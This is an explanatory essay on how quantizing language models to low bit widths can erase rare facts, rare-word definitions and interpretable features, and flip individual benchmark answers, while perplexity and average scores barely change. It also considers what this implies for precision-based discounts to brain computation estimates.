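# Abilities that low-bit language models lose while perplexity and benchmark scores hold, and what this means for brain FLOP estimates

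## Rounding a network's numbers, and why brain estimates draw on it

Quantization rounds a neural network's numbers to the nearest values on a coarse grid, so that each number takes fewer bits and the network is smaller and cheaper to run. Companies and hobbyists quantize large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because these models otherwise need a lot of memory. They usually judge a quantized model by its average accuracy on a few standard benchmarks and by perplexity, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of ordinary text (lower is better). If these figures barely change, they treat the quantized model as equivalent to the original.

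A quantized language model can get worse at recalling rare facts, working in languages other than English, retrieving information from long documents and completing tasks with many steps, even while its perplexity and benchmark averages hold. This matters to anyone choosing a model to run. It also affects estimates of the brain's computing power, which count the operations the brain performs each second. One argument for lowering these estimates is that intelligence can work with imprecise numbers. Quantized language models are the obvious evidence for this, so the size of their losses affects how far the estimates can be lowered.

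### Weights, activations and the rounding rule

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of multiplications by matrices of weights. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards, so an engineer can round them once, in advance, and inspect the result. The values the network computes while it runs, called activations, differ with every input, so the software has to round them as it goes.

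The usual baseline is BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Researchers in this field tend to call it "full precision", although elsewhere in computing the phrase refers to 32 or 64 bits. At 16 bits, the weights of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fill 326 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor could hold in 2022 (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022, *GPTQ*). Models with fewer bits per weight also tend to run faster, because a modern graphics processor usually takes more than a hundred times longer to load a number from memory than to do arithmetic with it (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022, *The case for 4-bit precision*).

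The simplest scheme is symmetric rounding to the nearest level. Take a group of numbers x that will share one scale, and let b be the bit width. The step between neighbouring levels is

s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where max|x| is the largest magnitude in the group. One divides each number by s, rounds to the nearest whole number, and multiplies by s again. The computer only has to store the whole numbers and one copy of s for the group. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so the whole numbers run from −7 to 7 and the grid has fifteen levels. At 8 bits the divisor is 127. (Some authors divide by 2^(b−1) instead, which makes the step slightly smaller and changes nothing important.)

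For the four numbers 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.6, the step at 4 bits is 0.9 / 7, or about 0.129. The last column of the table shows the results of the same procedure at 8 bits, where the step is about 0.007.

| Original | Divided by s | Rounded | Result at 4 bits | Result at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 2 | 0.257 | 0.298 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
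| −0.6 | −4.67 | −5 | −0.643 | −0.602 |

At 4 bits, 0.05 rounds to zero, as does any value smaller in magnitude than half a step, here 0.064. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) calls this range the deadzone. The three errors are nearly the same size, at 0.043 for 0.3, 0.05 for 0.05, and 0.043 for −0.6. A measure that only adds up the sizes of the errors would therefore hardly distinguish the value that was lost from the two that were slightly distorted.

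The largest value in a group sets the rounding step, so one outlier makes rounding coarser for every value that shares its scale. Replacing 0.9 with 9 raises the step to 1.29, and 0.3, 0.05 and −0.6 all become zero. Activations in large models contain such outliers. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found a handful of activation dimensions with magnitudes up to twenty times those of the others, and from about 6.7 billion parameters upwards these outliers appeared in every layer. Plain 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of their 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08. Perplexity returned to 12.45 when they gave each row and column its own scale and kept the outlier dimensions, about 0.1 percent of the total, in 16 bits.

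For weights, a remedy that takes less extra storage is to divide them into small blocks, each with its own step size. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer calculate that storing a 16-bit step size for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight. In one family of 4-bit models, smaller blocks improved accuracy almost as much as a fifth bit would have.

### Bit widths and methods

Weights and activations can have different bit widths, so researchers write both. W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. W4A4 uses 4 bits for both and is by far the hardest of the three to do well, because it rounds the activations, including their outliers, to a very coarse grid.

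A model that people call 4-bit is very often a W4A16 model. Its weights sit in memory at 4 bits, but the processor expands them to 16 bits just before it multiplies, so the arithmetic is not 4-bit. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes its own format this way, with one data type for storage and another, usually BF16, for computation.

Quantization methods also differ in when the rounding happens. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network, perhaps using a small sample of text for calibration. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network is still learning, so the weights can settle at values that lose less precision when rounded. But training a large model is expensive, and most people working with someone else's model can't do it. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training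 methods for language models account for nearly 70 percent of quantization papers since 2022.

Four rounding methods come up often. GPTQ (Frantar and colleagues) rounds a layer's weights column by column, adjusting the remaining weights after each column to compensate for the error in the layer's output. AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) finds the roughly 1 percent of weight channels that meet the largest activations, scales them up before rounding and scales the matching activations down, which reduces the relative error where it would do the most harm. BNB-nf4, the 4-bit format in the bitsandbytes library, spaces its sixteen levels unevenly to suit weights that follow a bell curve, so that each level receives about the same number of weights. FP8 stores 8-bit numbers in floating-point form, with a sign, an exponent and a few digits, so its levels are denser near zero.

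When used at 4 bits, the first three round only the weights, while FP8 models usually have 8-bit activations too. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, recommended a version with four exponent bits and three bits for the digits for both weights and activations. In a GPT-3-style model with 6.7 billion parameters, converting to this format after training gave a perplexity of 8.41, compared with 8.51 at 16 bits and 10.29 with 8-bit integers. Two formats of the same width can therefore perform quite differently.

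### The claim that 8 or even 4 bits are enough

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave, over the whole text, to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among eight equally likely tokens.

The researchers who built the early methods had reasons to rely on perplexity. It varies smoothly, so detecting a small change takes less data than it does with benchmark answers, which are either right or wrong. Frantar and colleagues called it a "very stringent accuracy metric", and Dettmers and Zettlemoyer judged it "sufficient and preferable" for evaluation after finding a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and average accuracy on four short tasks. That correlation is strong, but it comes from more than 35,000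 experiments on models of 19 million to 176 billion parameters at 3 to 16 bits, a range so wide that the worst models do badly on any measure. It is weaker evidence about one good model before and after rounding, where the differences are small and may affect particular abilities.

The claim that few bits suffice emerged in that period. In October 2022, Frantar and colleagues reported that GPTQ could reduce 175-billion-parameter models to 3 or 4 bits per weight with "negligible accuracy degradation", in about four hours on a single graphics processor. They wrote that earlier post-training methods had stayed accurate only at 8 bits. They measured accuracy mainly by perplexity, along with some standard tasks.

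Two months later, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer studied a different question, how best to use a fixed amount of memory. For example, 60 billion parameters at 4 bits take as much room as 30 billion at 8 bits. The larger, more coarsely rounded model generally performed better, and 4 bits was the best choice for nearly every model family and size they tried. Rounding may still cause a real loss, but the extra parameters more than made up for it on the tasks they used.

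Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) make a more recent and much better tested version of the claim in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*. They ran over 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and concluded that FP8 is effectively lossless, that well-tuned 8-bit integer models lose 1 to 3 percent per task on average, and that W4A16 models rival the 8-bit integer ones. The models' average scores on seven standard tests, including school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, were as follows.

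| Llama 3.1 size (parameters) | BF16 | FP8 (W8A8) | 8-bit integer (W8A8) | 4-bit integer (W4A16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 74.06 | 73.55 | 74.29 | 73.11 |
| 70 billion | 84.40 | 84.16 | 84.29 | 84.00 |
| 405 billion | 86.79 | 86.89 | 86.20 | 86.78 |

Two of the quantized models score above their own baselines, which gives some idea of how noisy such averages are. The largest drop below baseline in the table is under one point. On a harder set of benchmarks, the 4-bit version of the smallest model fell from 27.6 to 26.5. The same model had the largest relative drop on any of the seven tests, from 54.5 to 52.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of factual correctness.

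These are good results. Kurtić and colleagues also went beyond the usual tests to include code generation, open-ended chat and long inputs, but they tested a single family of models and mostly report averages. Earlier work generally covers less. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) note in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* that studies finding little loss have rarely used inputs above 2,000 tokens or outputs above 100.

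The claim does not hold at every bit width. When Zhao and colleagues applied AWQ to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, average accuracy was 61.2 percent at 4 bits, 54.7 percent at 3 and 22.3 percent at 2. At 2 bits, perplexity was nearly two million, meaning that the model no longer produced language. GPTQ and two other methods did hardly better at 2 bits on that model. Post-training methods therefore fail not far below the bit widths that people use.

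The standard explanation for tolerance above that floor is redundancy. IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency* compares a network to a majority vote, in which thousands of neurons carry the signal and a few errors do not change the outcome. The same explainer says the economic motive is that each halving of the bit width cuts the energy and chip area of a calculation by a factor of about four. It also cautions that some computations are so sensitive to precision that fewer bits change the result, which popular versions tend to omit.

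### From quantized models to the brain

Researchers estimate the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) by how often each one receives a spike (the electrical pulse neurons use to signal) and by the number of arithmetic operations needed to model the effect of one spike. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 operations per spike to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second).

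A FLOP is a basic arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on a pair of numbers, and the unit doesn't specify how many bits those numbers have. This allows an argument for lowering brain estimates, called the precision discount: if intelligence needs little numerical precision, then each of the brain's operations is a low-bit one and should count for less. The evidence comes from artificial networks, which write fluent text and pass examinations at 8 or 4 bits, so presumably a brain doesn't need 16 either.

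Part of that support is weaker than it looks, because a W4A16 model still does its multiplications in 16 bits and so is mostly evidence that weights can be stored coarsely. A larger problem is that most of the evidence that networks tolerate few bits consists of perplexity figures and averages over short benchmarks, and a discount based on it can be no more reliable than those measures. How to measure tolerance therefore needs to be settled before a discount is applied.

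## What perplexity leaves out, and the loss of rarely seen facts

Perplexity averages over every token in a test text, so an ability that matters for only a few of those tokens has little influence on it. The formula is

perplexity = exp(mean of −ln p(token))

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. The mean inside the brackets is the cross-entropy, and its unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a token at 0.05 adds 3.00.

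Suppose that 1 percent of the tokens in a text depend on rare facts, such as the birthplace of a minor painter, and that rounding lowers the model's probability for each of them from 0.5 to 0.05. The error on each of these tokens rises by 2.3 nats, but the mean over the whole text rises by only 0.023 nats. Perplexity therefore rises by a factor of exp(0.023), or 2.3 percent, for example from 8.00 to 8.19.

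Even that increase in perplexity disappears if the probabilities on the other 99 percent of tokens rise slightly, for example from 0.500 to 0.512. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, because grammar, common phrases and names from earlier in the passage already determine much of what comes next.

*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) described the problem early and introduced a benchmark called LLM-KICK. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) summarises its finding that compression can hardly change a model's perplexity yet considerably reduce its ability on knowledge-heavy tasks. Jaiswal and colleagues tested both quantization and pruning, which deletes weights, and their strongest example came from pruning. Their work showed the weakness of perplexity as a measure but left open how much knowledge quantization alone removes.

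### Closed-book questions with 4-bit activations

Sathyanarayanan and Xu studied that question in four small open models: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The number before the B is roughly the parameter count in billions. They rounded the activations entering every linear layer to 4 bits and left the weights at 16 bits. Linear layers are the matrix multiplications that account for most of a model's computation.

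These models are unusable with 4-bit activations unless the outliers are handled first. Sathyanarayanan and Xu used a rotation, a reversible mixing step that spreads each outlier over many values. They also tried several limits for clipping the largest values and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. The models in the table below are therefore about as good as tuning by perplexity could make them.

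The test of stored knowledge used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The models got five worked examples in the prompt but no text to look up the answers in, and only exact matches counted as correct.

| Model | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity with 4-bit activations | TriviaQA, correct answers | NQ-Open, correct answers |
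|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 8.36 (+7%) | 56.2% → 50.3% | 21.5% → 18.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 | 10.86 (+16%) | 35.5% → 29.6% | 14.4% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 | 8.67 (+10%) | 47.3% → 41.1% | 22.4% → 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 | 9.27 (+6%) | 53.4% → 45.9% | 18.0% → 16.0% |

Perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe as an increase most people would accept. Closed-book accuracy fell by 10 to 23 percent of its starting value. The Qwen3-4B row uses the better of two rotations.

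These percentages measure different things, so comparing their sizes proves little. More importantly, the number of facts each model lost can't be calculated from its rise in perplexity. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B both lost 5.9 points on TriviaQA, yet perplexity rose more than twice as much in the Qwen model. Gemma-2-2B had the smallest rise in perplexity and the largest loss on TriviaQA.

The models did much better when the prompt contained the answer. On CoQA, a reading test with short passages, accuracy fell by at most 6 percent at the tuned settings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B lost 5 to 8 percent of their starting scores, about half their relative loss on TriviaQA. A model that can no longer produce an answer may still recognise it among four choices, or guess it.

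Perplexity is much better at ranking settings than at showing how much damage each one does. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also made each model worse on purpose, for example by clipping too hard, by adding randomness to the rounding, or by skipping the rotation and using 6 bits. When they compared pairs of settings for the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity had also lost more closed-book accuracy in 33 of 34 pairs. A specialised test, in which the model had to recall which random token went with which key, ordered only 27 of the 34 pairs correctly. Some pairs were easy because they compared a tuned model with a deliberately bad one, but the result still supports the common practice of using perplexity to choose among settings for one model. The ranking is less reliable without the rotation, because the quantizer then rounds many small values to zero.

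### Which facts the models lost

All four models answered the same 2,000 questions, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu could track individual facts. At its best 4-bit setting, each model missed 139 to 164 questions that it had answered correctly at full precision, and correctly answered 44 to 58 that it had missed. They take this as evidence that rounding removes knowledge and doesn't just make answers noisier. The imbalance alone doesn't settle that, because each question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so random disturbance would also break more answers than it fixed. Better evidence is that different settings of the same model tended to lose the same answers, at up to 2.6 times the rate expected by chance.

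They had no count of how often each fact appears in the training data, so they counted how many of the other three models could answer the question at full precision, assuming that a fact few models know is a rare one. In three of the four models, rounding removed 43 to 51 percent of the correct answers that no other model could give, but only 6 to 9 percent of those that all three others could give. For Qwen3-1.7B the figures were 43 and 19 percent, but the 43 percent is a rough estimate because only 18 of its correct answers were ones that no other model had.

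Low initial confidence does not seem to fully explain these losses. Sathyanarayanan and Xu sorted the questions into four bands by the probability that each full-precision model gave to the correct answer. Within every band, the models lost 38 to 56 percent of the answers that no other model knew, compared with 9 to 12 percent of those that all the others knew.

They also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how several factors together change the odds of losing an answer. Each additional model that answered correctly multiplied those odds by 0.46, so the odds of losing a fact that all three other models got right were about a tenth of the odds for one that none of them got right. Once the regression included this count, the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave the correct tokens, made almost no difference. Perplexity is calculated from the same probabilities, so even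 a perplexity score computed on the answers themselves would be a poor guide to which facts rounding will remove.

The largest mismatch between perplexity and lost facts came from an artificial case. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations of Llama-3.2-3B without clipping them, then replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same overall size. Perplexity was 8.84 with the rounding error and 8.94 with the noise, a difference of about 1 percent. But of the 777 questions the model had answered at full precision, it could no longer answer 227 with the rounding error and 506 with the noise, more than twice as many.

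Nobody would deploy the noisy version, and in Qwen3-1.7B the difference was much smaller, at 247 lost answers against 211. The Llama case shows how poorly perplexity can track lost answers, though it probably does better in most cases. The noise had the same total size as the rounding error but was spread differently across the activations, which seems to explain the difference.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu then rounded the weights to 4 bits as well, and the models lost more facts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the loss on TriviaQA more than doubled, from 5.9 points to 13.3, while perplexity rose by less than 5 percent, from 8.36 to 8.74. A user who compared only the perplexity of the two versions would have no reason to suspect the additional loss. The other three models lost another 2 to 4 points each, again with perplexity rising by less than 0.4.

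### Rare words that a model can write but not define

Most people who run models on their own computers round only the weights. Many download files in GGUF, the format of the open-source program llama.cpp, which gives more bits to the sensitive parts of a network and fewer to the rest. In October 2026, Singh and colleagues tested 27 GGUF models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters. They used files that two providers had published, from 16 bits per weight down to a level called Q2_K, which averages about 2.6.

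Each model had two tasks for each of 429 rare English words, such as *pusillanimous* and *recondite*. One was to write three sentences that included the word, and the other was to define it in one sentence. A program marked the definitions against a list of synonyms. Two language models then marked all 98,409 definitions again, without being told which model or bit width had produced them. They agreed with each other on 96 percent, and each agreed with a human reviewer on 62 of 65 sampled definitions.

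Twenty-six of the models had a file at the 2.6-bit level. Three of these files were broken and produced almost no usable output. In the seven models below 2 billion parameters, accuracy on definitions fell by 20 to 67 percent of its starting value. Of the sixteen larger models with working files, fifteen lost 14 percent or less, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini lost 43 percent.

Many of the small models kept writing words whose meanings they had lost. IBM's Granite-4.0-H-1B included the requested word 91 percent of the time at 16 bits and 89 percent at 2.6 bits, while its correct definitions fell from 84 to 48 percent. At 16 bits it correctly defined *dirge* as a mournful song. At 2.6 bits it said that *dirge* is not a recognised English word, but when asked to use it, it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A reader who doesn't know the word might not notice anything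 wrong.

Part of this contrast arises because copying a word from the prompt is easier than explaining it, so Singh and colleagues also ran the definition task on 100 common words. Granite's performance fell by 12 percent on the common words, a change small enough to be chance, and by 44 percent on the rare words. The loss was significantly larger for rare words in six of the eight models below 2 billion parameters. Among the rare words that Granite could define at 16 bits, it lost 57 percent of the rarest third and 37 percent of the least rare third. Singh and colleagues measured rarity by word counts in large collections of text, which is more direct than counting how many other models know a fact.

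Singh and colleagues suggest that repeating a word depends on the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, while defining it depends on the layers in between, which GGUF rounds more coarsely. They did not examine the weights, so this is a guess, but it fits the fact that models with quite different internal designs failed in the same way.

Most of the damage occurred at lower bit widths than most people use. At Q4_K_M, the 4-bit level that the popular program Ollama downloads by default for several of these models, none of the 27 models with 1 billion parameters or more lost a significant share of its definitions. But a second provider's build of Llama-3.2-1B, which Singh and colleagues tested for comparison, lost 5 percent. Two of the three smaller models lost 8 and 13 percent.

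They also measured perplexity for nine sets of files. The broken 2.6-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B scored 21,797, against 9.04 at full precision. Across the nine sets, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. Two providers had rounded Llama-3.2-1B, and the build with the larger rise in perplexity had also lost more definitions.

But here too, the rise in perplexity was a poor guide to how much a model lost. At 2.6 bits, perplexity rose by 48 percent in Granite-4.0-H-1B, which lost 44 percent of its definitions, and by 45 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 4 percent. Absolute perplexity was also a poor guide. Qwen2.5-3B at 3 bits scored 15.38 and defined 47 percent of the rare words, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B at full precision scored 15.29 and defined 68 percent. Perplexity rose enough at 2.6 bits to show that the files were not lossless copies,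 but a user could not tell from it whether the loss would affect the abilities they needed.

### Interpretable features that change while perplexity improves

Researchers can also look for damage inside a model without asking it any questions. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often interpret these features. For example, one might respond to legal language. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether the features survive rounding.

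Duan used existing autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, and for Gemma-2-2B. Duan rounded each model's weights to between 8 and 4 bits with the simplest method, ran the original and rounded versions on the same text, and calculated the correlation between each feature's activity in the two versions. Features with a correlation above 0.9 counted as surviving, those between 0.5 and 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged.

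At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6 percent while 18.7 percent of the model's active features degraded, though none fell into the damaged category. At 6 bits, only 51 percent of the features survived, and perplexity either rose by 4 percent or fell by 3 percent, depending on how Duan split the text for scoring.

The improvement in perplexity is the weakest part of this result. Duan's full-precision Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 458.5 under one way of dividing the text and 46.4 under the other, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. Something in Duan's set-up was probably harming the model before any rounding, so a gain of a few percent is little evidence that 7-bit rounding would help a model running normally. The finding that features change more than perplexity does is better supported, because it also holds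 in Pythia-70M, where, at 7 bits, perplexity rose by 2.3 percent and 13.7 percent of the features degraded.

It is also unclear how much a degraded feature matters. Lowering the chosen cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the share of Pythia's features that survive at 6 bits from 62 to 80 percent, and Duan did not test whether the changes altered any of the model's answers. Still, researchers who identify a feature in the full-precision model, for example to monitor or steer the model's behaviour, can't assume that the same feature works in the quantized copy.

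Rare features were no more fragile than common ones in this experiment, and after allowing for other factors they survived slightly better. The strength of a feature's peak activity mattered most. In Gemma at 6 bits, only 5 percent of features survived in the quarter with the weakest peaks, compared with 92 percent in the quarter with the strongest. This need not contradict the findings on rare facts. A fact that a model met only a few times in training may leave weak traces. Singh and colleagues add that a definition depends on combining several features, so small errors in each could spoil the result. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

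### A study that found modest losses

Wang, Wang and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025). They tested Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on 9,696 simple prompts about facts such as a country's capital, a company's chief executive or a well-known person's mother. They rounded only the weights, using GPTQ, AWQ and the bitsandbytes library.

At 8 bits the models lost less than one percentage point. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63.3 percent correct to 60–61, Qwen2.5-14B from 73.1 to 70–71 with two of the three methods, and Llama3-8B from 77.6 to about 72. (Wang and colleagues label their GPTQ build of Llama3-8B, which scored 71.4, as 4-bit in one place and 8-bit in another. Judging by its score, it is probably 4-bit.) They concluded that quantization was still viable despite these losses, and that it occasionally improved recall.

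Their results include a large exception that the conclusion doesn't mention. The accuracy of the 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 73.1 to 25.2 percent, and its accuracy on chief executives fell from 58 to 2 percent. But the same build recalled facts almost as well as the original model on their other task, so a fault in the build, or in how it ran on the first task, is a more likely cause than a general loss of knowledge at 4 bits.

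Most of the apparent improvements came from the task in which the model had to combine two facts, for example to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Llama3-8B answered 4.5 percent of these questions at full precision, 20.9 percent after rounding with GPTQ and 19.6 percent with AWQ. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much. Wang and colleagues took the GPTQ and AWQ builds from an outside provider, and when they rounded the same model with bitsandbytes, it scored about 3 percent. A difference in how the files were set up would explain the gains better than a benefit from lower precision. The gains in the Qwen models were small or applied to only one of the two steps.

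Wang and colleagues found similarly uneven losses despite modest averages. The largest losses tended to be on facts that the full-precision model already recalled less reliably. In Qwen2.5-14B at 4 bits with bitsandbytes, accuracy on people's mothers fell from 59 to 49 percent and on their fathers from 63 to 56, while accuracy on capital cities stayed at 100. There were exceptions, such as the evolutions of Pokémon characters in Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy fell from 100 to 89 percent. But the average loss of under three points for Qwen2.5-14B understates the risk for less familiar facts.

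### Why the results differ

The table lists the main results, with each loss as a share of the starting accuracy. The tasks differ, so the losses are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | What they rounded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sathyanarayanan and Xu | 1.7 to 4 billion | Activations to 4 bits | 10–17% on TriviaQA, 11–23% on NQ-Open |
| Sathyanarayanan and Xu | 1.7 to 4 billion | Activations and weights to 4 bits | 17–26% on TriviaQA |
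| Wang and colleagues | 7 to 14 billion | Weights to 4 bits | 3–8% on simple facts, apart from one faulty build |
| Singh and colleagues | 1 to 14 billion | Weights to about 4 bits | No significant loss of definitions in the main set |
| Singh and colleagues | Below 2 billion | Weights to about 2.6 bits | 20–67% of definitions |

Rounding activations seems to do more harm than rounding weights to the same width. Llama-3.2-3B lost 10 percent of its TriviaQA score with 4-bit activations in one study, but no significant share of its rare-word definitions with weights averaging about 4 bits in another. Gemma-2-2B lost 14 percent on TriviaQA with 4-bit activations and 9 percent of its definitions with 2.6-bit weights. Trivia and definitions are different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of the studies tested the same closed-book questions with only the weights rounded and with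 only the activations rounded. The difference between rounding weights and rounding activations matters for the precision discount because W4A16 models, which have 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, still multiply in 16 bits.

Larger models also lose less. Singh and colleagues compared models of different sizes within six families, each with a single vocabulary across its sizes. The largest model lost less than the smallest in five families, and in the sixth the difference was under half a point. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tested the larger Qwen2.5-7B on closed-book questions, using 4-bit activations and the better rotation. It lost 1.8 points on TriviaQA, while the four smaller models lost between 5.9 and 7.5. Its perplexity rose by 6 percent, about as much as Gemma-2-2B's.

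A possible reason is that larger models have more spare room for each fact. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits barely changes this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cuts it to about 0.7 bits. If that is right, a small model that has filled most of its capacity must lose something at 4 bits, while a large model may have room left. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, offer some support. They store 7 and 8 billion parameters and use between 1 and 1.5 billion at a time, and at 2.6 bits they kept their definitions about as well as other models of their full size. This evidence is limited because it comes from only two models, one of which had only an 8-bit version as its baseline.

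The way researchers count losses could also explain some of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Wu and colleagues (2026) that found the opposite pattern for facts about people and things. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters lost a larger share of their accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. Singh and colleagues point out that a subject's popularity is not the same as a word's frequency, and that their own models of that size also held up well.

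A net accuracy score may also understate how many rare facts a model has lost, even on a test that asks about nothing else. Accuracy on obscure subjects starts low, so the model has many wrong answers that rounding can turn into right ones, and these offset the right answers it loses. Sathyanarayanan and Xu avoided this by looking only at questions the model had answered correctly before rounding. When Singh and colleagues did the same with their rare words, six of the seven small models were significantly more likely to lose the rarest ones. When they included words that the models had never been able to define, the effect was significant in only two.

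## Benchmark scores that stay level while the answers change

After a model is quantized, the correct answers it gains can offset the ones it loses. Suppose a model gets 720 of 1,000 benchmark questions right. After quantization, it misses 45 of those but gets 40 of the others right. Its score falls from 72.0 to 71.5 percent, and most people would call the two versions equivalent, even though 85 answers have changed between right and wrong.

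| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 675 | 45 | 720 |
| Original model wrong | 40 | 240 | 280 |
| Total | 715 | 285 | 1,000 |

Each of these 85 changes is a flip. The benchmark score depends only on the total number of correct answers, so it would be the same if the model had lost 5 correct answers and gained none, or lost 285 and gained 280.

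### Two other reasons why scores barely move

A multiple-choice test counts an answer as correct if the model gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the first is correct. If rounding changes these to 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, the answer still counts as correct, although its lead over the second option has fallen from 0.55 to 0.05. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) reports this pattern in models that answer questions about images. Across 12 combinations of bit widths, accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture stayed between 85.6 and 86.1 percent, while the models' scores for the answers shifted.

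Sampling error is the other reason, because a benchmark is only a sample of possible questions. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 1.4 points for 72 percent on 1,000 questions. For the difference between two independent runs it is √2 times larger, or 2.0 points, so the usual 95 percent margin is about 4 points. Someone who compares two such scores can't tell a real loss of 3 points from chance.

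A paired comparison, called McNemar's test, halves the margin here without adding questions. Both versions answer the same questions, so only the flips help show which version is better. If each of 85 flips were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the gap between losses and gains would have a standard deviation of √85, or about 9 questions. The gap of 5 in the example is well within what chance would produce. It would have to reach about 20 questions, or 2 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The test needs the individual answers, which published score tables usually leave out.

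### How many answers flip

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure of compression damage. They quantized chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi, two families of open models, in six ways and compared each result with its 16-bit original on ten tasks. Accuracy usually stayed within one point of the original. On seven of the tasks, 13.6 percent of answers flipped in the worst case, although accuracy also fell by 2.4 points in that case. Some models had a higher share of flipped answers on a set of school mathematics problems.

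The table shows their results on MMLU for GPTQ with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The last two columns are calculated from the change in accuracy and the share of flips.

| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits (points) | Answers flipped | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | −0.58 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.5% | −0.14 | 6.5% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
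| Llama 2 70B | 63.2% | −0.45 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Yi 6B | 63.0% | −1.53 | 9.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Yi 34B | 74.9% | −1.71 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 2.7% |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions. If Dutta and colleagues used all of them, a paired comparison shows a loss beyond chance in every model except Llama 2 13B. An unpaired comparison, with a margin of about 1.1 points, would have missed the losses in Llama 2 7B and 70B. The flips therefore show that many answers changed and that most of the small drops in average score are real, even though they look like noise.

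Gains come close to losses because the model's wrong answers change more easily than its right ones, even though a right answer on a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Wrong answers change more easily because they tend to have a smaller top margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. With the 4-bit format of the bitsandbytes library, it changed 5.0 percent of its right answers (3.2 percent of all questions) and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones (4.9 percent of all questions). About half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the third expected by chance, presumably because the correct option was often the model's second choice.

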